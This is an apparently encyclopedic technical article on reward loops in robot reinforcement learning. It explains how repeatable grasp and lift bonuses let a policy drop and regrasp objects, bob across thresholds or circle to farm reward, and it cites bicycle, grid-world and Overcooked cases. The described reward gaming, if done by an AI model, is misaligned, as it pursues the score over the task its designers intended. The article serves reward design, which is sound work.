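# Reward loops from repeated grasp and lift bonuses in robot manipulation

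## Background: staged rewards and bonuses that can be earned twice

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. A program scores what the robot does, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring behavior more likely. Engineers who train an arm to pick up an object and put it somewhere often score the intermediate steps too, with one bonus for the grasp and another for the lift. If the program gives those bonuses at every grasp and every lift, the robot can collect them repeatedly by dropping the object and picking it up again, which can earn more than finishing the task. This is an example of a reward loop (also called a "positive reward cycle"), a sequence of steps that returns a robot to its starting state with a positive sum of added rewards.

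### States, rewards and returns

Training runs in short time steps, often a small fraction of a second each. At each step the robot is in some *state*, which for an arm might include its joint angles, the position of the object and whether the gripper holds it. The robot takes an *action*, such as a motor command, the state changes, and the program returns a number, the *reward*. The *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. It is now usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network to increase the total reward. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a fresh start to a stop.

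Some episodes end because the task is over. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines a *terminal state* as one that leads only to itself and gives zero reward from then on. Other episodes end because a time limit runs out, perhaps with the object still in the air. This case is different and has its own problems.

What the learning algorithm tries to increase is the *return*, a sum of rewards in which later ones count for less:

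G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at step 0, r₁ the reward at step 1, and so on. The *discount factor* γ is a number no greater than 1. In Murphy's example, γ is 0.99, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. The robot therefore gains slightly by finishing sooner. Setting γ to 0.99 is also equivalent to assuming a 1% chance that the interaction ends at each step. Under that assumption, the interaction lasts about 100 steps on average, which is long enough to repeat a ten-step routine several times.

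The formula does not distinguish the reward for the task from a reward added to help. A unit of reward for grasping counts as much as a unit for finishing if both arrive at the same step.

### Why designers pay for the steps on the way

The simplest reward is given only for success. Lee, Devin and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Pick-and-Place*, used one to evaluate robots that stack oddly shaped objects. The reward is 1 if the gripper is open and the top object's center is within 3 cm horizontally of the bottom object's center and more than 2.5 cm above it, and 0 otherwise.

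A trial there lasts 400 steps. An untrained policy moves almost at random, so it would earn a reward of 1 only if it happened to reach the right object, close the gripper on it, lift it, carry it over the other object and let go, in that order. Until then, every episode scores zero, whether the gripper nearly grasped the object or the arm never approached it, so the rewards give the learning algorithm no information about which actions to favor.

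Policies often get stuck at grasping. An, De Vincenti and colleagues (2025) call it an exploratory bottleneck in *Collaborative Loco-Manipulation for Pick-and-Place Tasks with Dynamic Reward Curriculum*, because a robot can't lift an object it hasn't grasped, so a policy that never happens to grasp the object never reaches the later stages of the task.

Designers therefore add rewards for intermediate stages. A reward added to speed up learning is a *shaping reward*, F, and the reward for completing the real task is the *success reward*, R. Lee and colleagues split stacking into five stages for training in simulation: reach and grasp, lift, hover, stack, and move the gripper away. *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026) uses three staged rewards for pick-and-place: one each for approaching the object, grasping it, and moving it toward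 the goal. It gives the usual reason for staged rewards, which is that they carry more information early in training.

Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamic Pick-and-Place for a Legged Manipulator*, describe what often happens without careful shaping: the policy settles into some locally good behavior in an early stage and never completes the task. (Badly chosen stage rewards can produce the same symptom.)

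Besides staged rewards, training can include episodes that start partway through the task. *Support2Sim* (2026) starts 15% of its training episodes with the target already in the gripper and another 10% with the robot holding it above the goal, so the policy practices the late stages before it can reach them unaided.

### Three ways to pay for a stage

"A bonus for grasping" can mean at least three different things in code, and they go wrong in different ways.

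An *entry bonus* is a reward given on the step when a stage condition, such as "object grasped", changes from false to true. *Beyond Imitation* (2026), which fine-tunes robot policies that follow written instructions, uses one in its sparse pick-and-place reward. The reward is 0.2 when a grasp succeeds, 1 when the object lands in the container, -0.4 if the object later leaves the container, and zero on every other step. Dropping the object on the way to the container therefore carries no penalty. The written rule does not limit how many grasps it rewards. If the code has no limit either, grasping, dropping and grasping again is a reward loop that yields 0.2 per round before discounting.

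A *per-step stage reward* is given on every step while its condition is true. The same paper has a dense version of the same task that works this way, with a term that stays on as long as the robot holds the object. The pick-place task in Meta-World, a standard set of simulated manipulation tasks, also uses a per-step reward. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), the task's current reward ranges from 0 to 10 at each timestep and reaches 10 when the robot has solved the task. Dropping the object stops a per-step reward, so the robot gains nothing by dropping it just to pick it up again. The robot may well gain by holding still with the object in its gripper, which looks quite different but also technically meets the definition of a reward loop, one step long.

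Miller, Almheiri and colleagues (2026) encountered a related problem in *Into My Arms* while training a humanoid robot for tasks such as moving a mannequin from a bed to a wheelchair. They rewarded precise placement at every timestep, so the robot rushed to the goal to collect the reward for longer and became less precise.

A designer can also pay for progress. This needs a *potential*, a number Φ(s) for each state s that is usually higher the closer the state is to success. If s′ is the state that follows s, a reward for progress that ignores setbacks is

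F = max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)).

Rewarding only increases in Φ, the object's height in centimeters, is appealing because it never penalizes a clumsy early policy for a slip. But it also lets the policy earn the same reward repeatedly. Raising the object by 10 cm earns 10, lowering it earns nothing, and raising it again earns another 10. Miller and colleagues also replaced their placement reward with a progress reward, but theirs subtracts for a setback what it added for the advance, so a round trip sums to zero before discounting. Potential-based shaping, F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), applies the same idea with a discount factor γ.

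Published descriptions don't always make clear whether a reward is a one-time bonus for entering a stage or is given at every step. Jung and colleagues label each stage in their reward table "sparse" or "dense", and their term for grasping success falls under "sparse". But they write it as an on-off indicator, which specifies the values the term can take, not how often the robot receives it. The task-decomposition paper describes its grasp reward as "activated upon successful contact and stable gripper closure", which could describe either kind. Anyone judging such a design has to check the code or a step-by-step log of rewards.

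### A pick-and-place example with numbers

This example has one arm, one object and one goal. Step numbering starts at 0, the discount factor γ is 0.99, and the robot gets an entry bonus of 1 for grasping the object and 2 for lifting it.

| Step | What happens | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The object lies free | 0 |
| 5 | The robot grasps the object | 1 |
| 8 | The robot lifts the object | 2 |
| 9, if it loops | The robot drops the object, which lies free again | 0 |
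| 30, if it finishes | The robot places the object at the goal and the episode ends | R = 10 |

The program keeps no record of earlier bonuses, so it gives both again whenever the robot repeats the grasp and lift. If the robot drops the object at step 9, it is back where it started by step 10. It grasps again at step 15, lifts at step 18 and drops at step 19. Each loop takes 10 steps and earns 3 units of reward before discounting.

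A robot that keeps hold of the object collects those 3 units once. At step 30 it gets the success reward, which is worth 10 × 0.99³⁰ ≈ 7.40 when discounted to step 0. The episode then ends, so the robot gets no further reward. Repeating the loop forever gives a higher total discounted reward than finishing the task this way.

The example assumes that a dropped object comes to rest exactly where it began. Real objects roll, but in practice the robot only needs to be able to grasp the object again in about the same number of steps.

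Suppose the program replaces both bonuses with a reward of 1 for every step the robot holds the object. Placing the object at step 30 earns 21.1 for holding it from step 5 to step 29 and 7.4 for success, for a total of 28.5. If the episode has no time limit, gripping the object at step 5 and never letting go earns 95.1, so that is the best policy.

Suppose instead that the designer rewards increases in potential and ignores decreases, with a potential of 0 for a free object, 1 for a grasped one and 3 for a lifted one. Grasping the object then earns 1, lifting it earns 3 − 1 = 2, and dropping it earns max(0, 0 − 3) = 0. These rewards are identical to the entry bonuses, so they create the same loop.

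### A published stage-wise reward

An and colleagues used a full set of stage rewards to train four-legged robots with one arm each to carry a box by its handles, alone or in pairs. They divided the job into seven stages, S0 to S6, each with its own reward terms meant to get the robot to the next stage.

| Stage | Term | What it pays for | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| S0 | Gripper ready pose | Gripper horizontally close to the handle and in line with it | 2 |
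| S1 | Gripper grasp pose | Gripper vertically close to the handle and in line with it | 20 |
| S1 | Object grabbed | +1.0 if the robot has grasped the handle | 10 |
| S1 | Grab action | High grasp probability with the handle in the gripper, low without | 0.2 |
| S2 | Object height | Height of the object, up to a maximum | 100 |
| S3 | Object to goal velocity | Speed of the object toward the goal | 50 |
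| S3 | Object to goal distance | Closeness of the object to the goal | 50 |
| S4 | Object drop | Distance of the object below its maximum height | 100 |
| S5 | Grab action in range | Low grasp probability, from S5 onward | 100 |
| S6 | Object released in goal | +1.0 if the object is in the goal and out of the gripper | 100 |
| S6 | Stage progress | Number of the current stage | 2 |
| S6 | Arm in default pose | Arm close to its resting position | 20 |

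An and colleagues define each of the twelve reward terms as a function of the current state, multiply it by its weight and add up the results at every step. The robot therefore earns the "object grabbed" reward for as long as the handle is in the gripper, and at full weight this comes to 10 per step. This term is the easiest to misread, because "+1.0 if handle grasped" could describe a one-time reward for the act of grasping. The robot likewise keeps earning the height reward while the box hangs motionless in the air. Despite its name, "stage progress" rewards the robot for the stage it is in, whether or not it has just advanced.

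The weights change only between episodes. If an episode ends in S2, for example, the program multiplies the weights of the S2 terms by a constant for the next episode, up to the maximum in the table, and divides the other weights by the same constant, down to a floor.

The robot can also return to an earlier stage. An and colleagues allow this around pickup and release so that the robot can practice recovering. In training, a poor grasp often let the box slip, which sent the robot from S2 back to S0. Under their per-step rewards, the robot then receives less reward until it has the handle again. If they had instead given a bonus for entering each stage, without tracking which bonuses had already been given, the robot would have earned the grasp bonus again every time it slipped and recovered.

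Per-step rewards, however, can keep a policy from moving on to the next stage. On a simpler task, in which the gripper had to visit four points in order, An and colleagues tested a variant that cut the rewards of each completed stage to the minimum. The policy never got past S1, because moving on meant giving up a reward it could already collect for a stage that gave none at first. Jung and colleagues also switch off the reward terms of earlier stages, and their robot succeeds in 86% of simulated trials, so switching them off doesn't by itself prevent success. Presumably much depends on how soon the policy starts to earn rewards in the next stage.

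## How to find a reward loop and work out what it pays

A designer can look for reward loops on paper, before any training, in four steps:

1. List every condition that triggers a bonus when it becomes true.
2. For each condition, find the quickest way to make it false and then true again.
3. Add up the discounted rewards of one such round, v, and count its steps, k.
4. Compare v/(1 − γᵏ), the value of repeating the round forever, with the value of finishing the task.

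The arithmetic is easy. It's much easier to miss a condition, or to miss a quick way of triggering it again.

### Listing the conditions

One line of reward code can contain more than one condition. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), which examines robot training setups written by language models, includes a success reward written by Anthropic's model Claude. The reward is 2.0 if the robot has grasped the object and raised it by more than 0.04 (presumably meters), and 0 otherwise. The paper lists it as an example of a reward that comes too late to guide early learning. As written, it's a per-step reward. If a programmer turned it into an entry bonus, the list of ways to trigger it would include both raising a held object past the threshold and losing and regaining the grip on an object that is already high enough.

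A success bonus can also be part of a reward loop if the episode continues after success. Miller and colleagues give their humanoid a bonus "once all object keypoints reach their goals" and another when it returns to its default posture with the object still in place. Here "once" probably means "as soon as", which leaves open whether the robot could nudge the object off the goal, push it back and get the bonus again. They did notice a related problem, which is that the robot can collect the reward for returning to its default posture while pushing the object aside, unless the program switches off that reward whenever the object is away from its goal.

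A condition can't create a reward loop if it can become true only once per episode. In *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning* (2021), Zhai, Baek and colleagues build their theory on such conditions, which they call one-way. In their test mazes, the agent can't drop a key after picking it up, and unlocked doors stay unlocked. A gripper can always let go, so "object grasped" is not one-way unless the program records the bonuses it has given. *ELLA* (2021), a method that rewards an agent for completing simple instructions on the way to a harder one, keeps such a record and caps the bonus for each instruction in each episode.

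Deleting every bonus on the list would also remove the loops, but it can make the policy worse at the task. *FlowDPG* (2026) trains a real robot arm to open a case, handle a pod and close the case again. It gives a bonus at each change of stage and a separate reward for progress within a stage. When the experimenters removed both and kept only the final bonus, the policy often skipped the pod, and its stage coverage ended at 60%, below that of the base policy.

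### The value of a loop and the break-even success reward

If one round is worth v and takes k steps, the second round is worth γᵏv, because it comes k steps later. The third is worth γ²ᵏv, and so on. The total is

v + γᵏv + γ²ᵏv + … = v/(1 − γᵏ).

In the pick-and-place example, the robot gets 1 at step 5 and 2 at step 8, and is ready to start again after 10 steps:

v = 1 × 0.99⁵ + 2 × 0.99⁸ ≈ 0.95 + 1.85 = 2.80

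v/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) ≈ 2.80/0.0956 ≈ 29.2

Placing the object immediately earns the same 2.80 in bonuses plus 7.40 for success, for a total of 10.2, while looping forever earns nearly three times as much.

Penalties also count toward v, but small ones make little difference. The grasping skill in *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* (2026) has a penalty of 0.02 per step. Over a ten-step round, that would subtract about 0.2 from the reward, which is 3 here before discounting.

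How large would the success reward have to be? Placing at once is worth 2.80 + 0.740R, so it beats looping forever only if

R > (29.2 − 2.80)/0.740 ≈ 35.8.

At this break-even R, the two behaviors earn the same return. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) recommends looking for points of this kind, though it uses them to find out how much risk is acceptable under a reward function. It also recommends a simpler check, which is to take two trajectories where people would agree on which is better and see whether that one gets the higher return. For the robot arm, an obvious pair is placing the object and dropping and regrasping it forever.

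*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) explains that the reward function and the discount factor together determine which trajectories rank higher. In the example, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 without changing any rewards increases the break-even R from 35.8 to about 305.

Zhai and colleagues give an example of a loop that no reasonable success reward would fix. The goal is worth 10, an intermediate state is worth 100, and γ is 0.9. The agent can collect the 100 again at every step by walking into a wall, which keeps it in the same state. Here k is 1, so the loop is worth 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, and a policy that follows the computed values never goes to the goal. Zhai and colleagues advise keeping rewards for repeatable states small relative to the final reward. That's reasonable, but how small they need to be depends heavily on γ and k. In this example, even with the goal one step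 away, the repeatable reward would have to be below 1, a tenth of the final reward.

So far the comparison has been between looping forever and not looping at all. The robot could also loop a few times and then finish. Write L for the value of looping forever and P for the value of placing at once. Looping n times and then placing is worth

(1 − γᵏⁿ)L + γᵏⁿP,

which always lies between P and L. If episodes have no time limit and γ is below 1, one of the two extremes is therefore best, and the designer doesn't have to check the mixtures.

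The same calculation may be easier to follow one round at a time. An extra round before placing adds v to the return, but it delays everything else by k steps, which reduces the return by (1 − γᵏ)P. In the example, the round adds 2.80 and the delay subtracts 0.97, so the robot gets a higher return by looping again. The same is true after the next round.

### Looping first and succeeding later

Without discounting (γ = 1), delaying the reward for finishing the task doesn't reduce its value. Each extra round therefore adds its full reward to the total, as long as the robot still has time to finish afterwards.

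The total reward of an endless loop is infinite in this case, so the comparison only makes sense if every episode ends. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides on a 1999 paper by Ng, Harada and Russell, gives the usual assumption that the task eventually reaches a terminal state under every policy. A robot that can drop and regrasp an object forever violates this assumption, so we assume a time limit that stops each episode after 200 steps, numbered 0 to 199.

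| Behavior | Bonuses | Success reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place the object at step 30 | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Loop until the time limit (20 loops) | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| Loop 16 times, then place the object at step 190 | 51 | 10 | 61 |

A seventeenth loop would push the placement to step 200, one step too late. So the best policy drops the object 16 times and then completes the task. (It needs some way to tell the time, such as a step counter among its inputs, to do this exactly.)

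This policy succeeds in every episode, so the success rate alone doesn't reveal the fault. The fault shows up in the time to success, which is 190 steps instead of 30, and in the number of grasps per episode.

Raising R doesn't stop the looping. With R = 1,000, the robot earns 1,003 by placing at once and 1,051 by looping 16 times first. The difference is 48, the same as with R = 10, because both policies collect R in full. R only affects whether the robot finishes. It earns more by looping until the time limit if R is below 9, and by finishing at the last opportunity if R is above 9. A designer who increases R until the success rate looks good will therefore still have a robot that loops before it finishes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation with Concept Networks* (2017) has a stricter rule for sizing the success bonus, which accounts for the time left in the episode.

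Klassen's slides contain a similar case, in which a bicycle moves along a row of states that leads to a goal worth 100. Each step has a reward of -1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 for each step toward the goal and nothing for a step away. A step forward now earns 2 and a step back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. After 100 round trips, the bicycle has earned as much as the goal is worth, and it can still collect the goal's reward.

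Discounting lowers the return from delayed placement, but not enough to remove the incentive to loop in the pick-and-place example. With γ = 0.99 and the same 200-step limit, looping 16 times and then placing gives a discounted return of 25.4, compared with 25.3 for looping to the limit and 10.2 for placing at once. The success rate would still be perfect because the policy with the highest return ends by placing the object.

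### Faster loops that need no drop

Dropping the object is the obvious way to trigger the bonuses again, but it's slow. Suppose the program counts the object as lifted when its height is above some threshold. The robot can hold the object right at that height and move it up and down slightly, so that it crosses the threshold upward every two steps. It never lets go, and it collects the lift bonus of 2 each time. Counted from the first lift, this is worth

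2/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 100.

This loop's value, discounted to step 0 and including the single grasp bonus, is 93.7, more than three times that of the drop loop. The break-even R is now about 123. A designer who had found only the drop loop might have set R to 50 and wrongly thought that was enough.

In the undiscounted version with 200 steps and R = 10, the robot would never place the object, because bobbing until the time limit gives a total reward of 193 and stopping in time to place the object gives 181. In this version, the fault does show up in the success rate.

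Average reward per step gives a quick way to compare loops. When k is much smaller than 1/(1 − γ), 1 − γᵏ is roughly k(1 − γ), so the value of a loop is roughly its average reward per step divided by 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, that means multiplying the average by 100. The drop loop earns 3 in 10 steps, so its value is about 30. Bobbing earns 2 in 2 steps, so its value is about 100. Both estimates are close to the exact values. A small bonus on a very short loop can therefore matter more than a large one on a long loop.

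If the designer can draw the task as a small graph of states and moves, a computer can find the loop with the highest average reward per step. This is a standard problem, and *Polynomial Value Iteration Algorithms for Detrerminstic MDPs* (2013) reviews several ways to solve it. One of them, Karp's algorithm, takes time proportional to the number of states times the number of moves. The search can ignore any loop that passes through the same state twice, because that loop splits there into shorter loops, at least one of which has an average at least as high. *Regret Analysis in Deterministic Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves this for tasks in which each action always has the same result. A real gripper sometimes slips, so its v and k are at best averages over many attempts.

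Very short loops seem to be an old problem. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot whose designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The robot "vibrates" against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tries to score.

A sensor can produce the same effect with hardly any movement. Programs often decide whether a robot has grasped something by comparing a contact force with a threshold. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) does this for a robot hand, setting a contact label to 1 if any fingertip's reading passes the threshold. It uses the on-off label because the label varies less than the force, which spikes at the moment of touch. The label works well for predicting how objects move, which is the paper's purpose, but it can fail badly as the trigger for an entry bonus. If the robot grips so lightly that the force keeps crossing the threshold, the label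 flickers, and every flicker counts as a new grasp. At one grasp bonus every two steps, the discounted total from the first grasp onward is 1/(1 − 0.99²) ≈ 50 times the bonus. The policy only needs to try such a light grip by chance, after which training will favor it.

How quickly a condition can become true again depends on how it is coded. MushroomRL's *Source code for mushroom_rl.environments.isaacsim_envs.a1_walking* trains a four-legged robot to walk and rewards each foot when it lands after time in the air. The program treats a foot as touching the ground if the force is above a threshold now or was above it one step earlier, so a one-step gap in the signal doesn't count as a new landing. The reward is also proportional to the time in the air minus half a second, so a landing after less than half a second is penalized.

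*Interaction Latents as Actions for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) defines holding more strictly, in a reward that penalizes bad contact. Holding begins after three consecutive frames of contact with the gripper closed and lasts until the gripper opens. If a grasp bonus used this definition, flicker during a grasp couldn't trigger it again. The robot would have to open the gripper, close it and keep contact for three frames, which takes at least four steps and probably more. At four steps per round, the loop would still be worth about 25 with a bonus of 1. This kind of filter therefore prevents accidental loops but only slows down deliberate ones.

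### Progress rewards that ignore setbacks

A progress reward max(0, Φ(s′) − Φ(s)) rewards any increase in the potential, so there is no list of conditions to check. But a general formula gives the reward a loop yields, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) give a short proof in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*.

Take any loop, and write down the change in Φ at each step. The loop ends in the state where it began, so Φ ends at its starting value and the changes add up to zero. The increases must therefore add up to the same amount as the decreases. Call this amount A. The absolute values of all the changes then add up to 2A. The reward counts the increases and ignores the decreases, so the loop pays A:

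reward for one loop = ½ × (sum of |Φ(s′) − Φ(s)| over the loop).

The reward from a loop is positive whenever the potential Φ changes along it. Choosing a better potential can't fix this, because Φ must be constant around every loop to avoid rewarding any of them. Such a potential gives the robot no guidance about picking up an object that it can also put down.

The potential from the example changes by +1, +2 and −3 over the drop loop. The absolute values add up to 6, and the loop's reward is half of that, 3. Bobbing across the lift threshold changes the potential by −2 and +2, for a reward of 2.

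The formula gives the reward before discounting. With discounting, the value also depends on when the increases occur. Khabibullaev and Dandekar give A/(1 − γᵏ) as an upper limit on the value of repeating the loop. For the drop loop, this limit is 31.4, slightly above the actual value of 29.2.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar give the example of an agent in a grid world that steps back and forth between two neighboring cells. Each round takes six actions, because the agent has to turn around, and earns about 0.118. Repeated forever at γ = 0.99, the loop is worth about 2.0, while the goal is worth at most 1. None of the 20 agents they trained with this reward learned the task.

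Sensor noise can also create a reward loop here, even without a threshold. Suppose Φ is the object's height in centimeters, and the height reading alternates between two values 1 mm apart while the robot holds the object still. Each increase in the reading earns 0.1. Because this happens every two steps, the discounted total is about 5, half the reward for lifting the object 10 cm.

If a progress reward also subtracts for setbacks, as Miller and colleagues' does, the increases and decreases in a loop cancel before discounting. *Demonstration-Free Skill Composition for Navigation and Manipulation* keeps the max(0, …) but compares each value with the highest so far in the episode, rather than with the previous step's value. Lifting the object to the same height again then gives no further reward. If the height reading is noisy, the robot can still gain a little whenever the noise produces a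 new highest reading, but those gains can't total more than the highest reading minus the starting one.

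## Where such loops have been seen

The best-documented reward loop involves a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance the bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In a passage that Klassen quotes, they explain that their first experiments rewarded the agent for progress towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters.

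Circling earns reward because part of each lap brings the agent closer to the goal. On a circle with a radius of 20 m, the point nearest the goal is 40 m closer to it than the farthest point, so each lap gains 40 m and then loses it. If the reward was proportional to the distance gained, which the quoted passage doesn't specify, the agent was rewarded for 40 m of progress for every 126 m it rode. A radius of 50 m would give the same rate, with 100 m of progress for every 314 m. Riding straight to the goal would earn about three times as much per meter, but the rewards would stop on arrival.

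Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues, in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, reproduced the problem in a 20 × 20 grid, where an agent has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right. The agent gets a reward of 1 for every move right or down, in any cell, and loses nothing for moving left or up. An episode ends at the goal or after 10,000 steps. In 50 runs of 100 episodes each, the agents got worse at the task as training went on, because they had discovered a positive reward cycle. Worsening performance is a useful warning sign, since a policy that hasn't learned the task yet tends to stay flat or improve.

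With their γ of 0.99, stepping right and left forever is worth about 50. If a move into a wall leaves the agent in place, as in most grid worlds, the agent can do better by pushing against the right-hand or bottom wall, which earns 1 at every step and is worth 100. An agent next to the goal could do this instead of taking the last step, so the goal would have to be worth more than 99 for the agent to prefer it.

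The same kind of reward did less harm in Harutyunyan and colleagues' second experiment, in which the agent moves a cart to balance a pole on it. The agent earned extra reward for moving the cart in the direction the pole was leaning. They point out that getting stuck in a reward cycle can be good in this task, because the aim is to keep going as long as possible. The reward still changes which policy is best, since an agent that holds the pole perfectly upright never earns it. But a designer who looked only at how long the pole stayed up might not notice the problem.

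The soccer robot that "vibrates" against the ball, a standard story about reward shaping, is a less certain case. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) discusses it and traces well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that aren't based on a potential. A trained robot reportedly behaved this way, but Ng, Harada and Russell were passing on other people's experience, so the details are harder to check than those of the bicycle. Of the old cases, this one is the most like a grasp bonus, because contact with a ball, like contact with an object in a gripper, can end and begin again within a couple of steps.

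### Exploits in robot manipulation

Miller and colleagues describe two exploits in their work on carrying objects and people. They observed the first, in which the robot gave up precision to start collecting a per-step placement reward sooner. Their simulated robot acts 30 times a second, and the shorter episodes last 10 seconds, or 300 steps. Suppose perfect placement earns 1 per step. A robot that finishes after 6 seconds with perfect precision earns 120 by the end of the episode, while one that finishes after 5 seconds but scores only 0.9 per step earns 135. Discounting increases the faster robot's advantage.

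In the second exploit, the agent pushes the object aside while collecting the reward for returning to the default posture. Miller and colleagues write only that the agent "can" do this without a safeguard, so it is unclear whether they saw it in training or worked it out beforehand.

Neither exploit involves dropping an object and picking it up again, and their setup gives the robot little opportunity to do so, because an episode ends if the object falls below a certain height. For the longer of their two simulated transfers from bed to wheelchair, they describe the result of each of five training runs with a simpler baseline. One policy carried the human model upside down by the ankles, two launched it into the air, one flipped it through 360 degrees, and one succeeded. Since they reported this strange behavior, they would probably also have mentioned a policy that repeatedly dropped the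 model and picked it up again.

### Rules that limit repeat bonuses

Reward rules that would prevent a loop are also evidence, but weaker evidence than a misbehaving agent, since the designer may have had a different reason for the rule.

In *Learning Generalizable Visual Representations via Interactive Gameplay* (2019), Weihs, Kembhavi and colleagues trained agents to play a version of hide-and-seek in simulated living rooms and kitchens. One agent hides an object, such as a cup or a loaf of bread, and another looks for it. An agent earns a bonus the first time it opens a particular object, such as a cupboard, in an episode. The bonus is 0.4 while the hider explores the room, 0.2 while it chooses a hiding place, 0.1 while it moves the object there, and 0.06 while the seeker searches.

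In all of these stages except moving the object, the agent can also close whatever it has opened. Without the first-time rule, the seeker could open and close the same cupboard over and over. Each step has a penalty of 0.01, so one round would earn 0.06 − 0.02 = 0.04. The seeker has at most 500 steps, so it could complete 250 rounds and earn 10 in total, compared with 1 for finding the object. With a discount factor of 0.99, the loop would still be worth about 2.

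Weihs and colleagues apply a similar rule to hiding the object. The first successful placement earns a reward of between 0.025 and 0.52, depending on how hard the hiding place is to use, and every later attempt to place the object carries a penalty of 0.1.

However, they may not have had loops in mind. According to the comments in their reward algorithms, the opening bonus is meant to encourage the agent to try opening objects, but the comments don't explain why it is limited to the first time. An obvious alternative reason is that opening a cupboard usually shows the agent something new only the first time.

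A similar loop could arise in Overcooked, a simulated kitchen in which two agents cook and deliver soup. Its designers often add a bonus for picking up a dish, because an agent needs one to serve the soup. This bonus is much like one for grasping, since an agent can also put the dish down on a counter. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) counts picking up a dish as useful only when there are no dishes on the counter and the players aren't already carrying enough of them. An agent that puts a dish on the counter therefore can't earn the bonus by picking it up again or by fetching another one. The condition may exist for this purpose, but the definition doesn't include a reason. It would also discourage an agent from wasting time fetching a clean dish when one is already within reach.

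Other descriptions of Overcooked rewards don't mention such a condition. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), picking up a plate earns 3 and delivering a soup earns 20. If every pickup counts, seven pickups earn more than one delivery.

*VS-Bench* (2025), which uses the game to test AI models that work with both images and text, gives 2 points for picking up a dish when a pot contains onions or is cooking. Taken literally, this rule lets an agent put one onion in a pot and then earn 2 points every two steps by putting down a dish and picking it up again. Twenty rounds take 40 of an episode's 50 steps and earn 40 points. That equals the score for two complete soups, the number *VS-Bench* says its optimal agents deliver per episode. Either the code has a further condition that the description omits, or the optimal agents' score isn't the highest possible. Finding out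 which would require checking the code.

### Why reports of dropping and regrasping are scarce

First-hand reports of a trained robot repeatedly grasping and releasing an object, or lifting and dropping it, to collect a bonus are hard to find. The bicycle example does show that trained agents can find reward loops, and the arithmetic in the pick-and-place example shows that this loop can increase total reward.

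This isn't because the loop is hard to discover. A policy that has only just learned to grasp often drops things, as An and colleagues found when their robots' grip on the box slipped. With untracked entry bonuses, such a policy would repeat the loop many times before it first finished the task.

A more likely explanation is that many published rewards for grasping don't reward dropping an object and picking it up again. *HANDFUL* (2026), which trains a robot hand to grasp a block and then do something else with it, adds up rewards for reaching, grasping and lifting at every step. Its grasp reward is the fraction of selected contact points close to the block, so the robot loses this reward when it lets go. *DexRepNet++* (2026) likewise adds separate terms for approaching an object, lifting it and bringing it to a target. The approach term is highest, at 0.3, when all the fingertips touch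 the object, and it falls as they move away, so the robot gains nothing by dropping the object, as with other per-step rewards.

Some designs limit a bonus that a robot could otherwise collect twice. In *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026), a robot hand moves an object into a given position and orientation. It receives a one-time bonus for getting the object there, a reward at every step for keeping it there, and a penalty for dropping it.

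Many episodes also end before a second round can start. In the picking task of *Evolving Dexterous Robots from Scratch* (2026), the robot earns rewards for touching an object, lifting it and holding it still. If it drops the object, it loses 10 and the episode ends. Either the penalty or the ending would probably be enough on its own to prevent repeated dropping and regrasping. In the pick-and-place example, a penalty of 10 for each drop would turn a gain of 3 per round into a loss of 7. The penalty wouldn't affect a robot that collects the lift bonus by moving the object up and down without letting go. The paper also evaluates each robot design by how long it keeps hold of the object in a 60-second test while a force pulls on it, so a robot that kept dropping the object would do badly whatever its reward.

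*MAT* (2019), which trains a robot hand to grasp by touch, ends the episode after one attempt to lift the object and gives a reward only if the attempt succeeds. It also subtracts 0.05 if the robot reopens its hand before any finger has closed by more than 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), with the stated purpose of stopping it from reopening its fingers too often. Closing the fingers earns nothing by itself, so repeatedly opening and closing them could not have been a reward loop, even though the penalty resembles a defense against one. At most, the penalty is evidence that the designers saw or expected a robot that hesitated.

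Designers can also prevent loops by accident. *Comparing Task Simplifications to Learn Closed-Loop Object Picking Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives intermediate rewards for lifting objects, but shifts the rewards to negative values so that the robot finishes as quickly as possible. If the reward is negative at every step, even when the robot lifts something, no sequence of steps can have a positive total, and lifting an object again would only make the penalty smaller for a moment.

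Unpublished failures probably account for some of the gap as well. A designer who watches a robot pick up and drop the same block twenty times can usually guess what is wrong, and the fix may be one line of code, which leaves little to publish. Even the bicycle's circles appear only in an account of the first experiments, and the paper's abstract describes the method that worked. Miller and colleagues likewise mention their robot's rush to the goal in an appendix, to explain why they changed the reward.

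Some loops may go unnoticed in papers that report only success rates, because a robot can loop many times and still place the object before the time limit.

It's hard to tell how much each of these explanations contributes. Reports are scarce partly because some designs give reward at every step or end the episode after a drop. A design that repeats its bonus for each new grasp or lift and continues after a drop has neither protection, so the scarcity of reports is not very reassuring for a designer.

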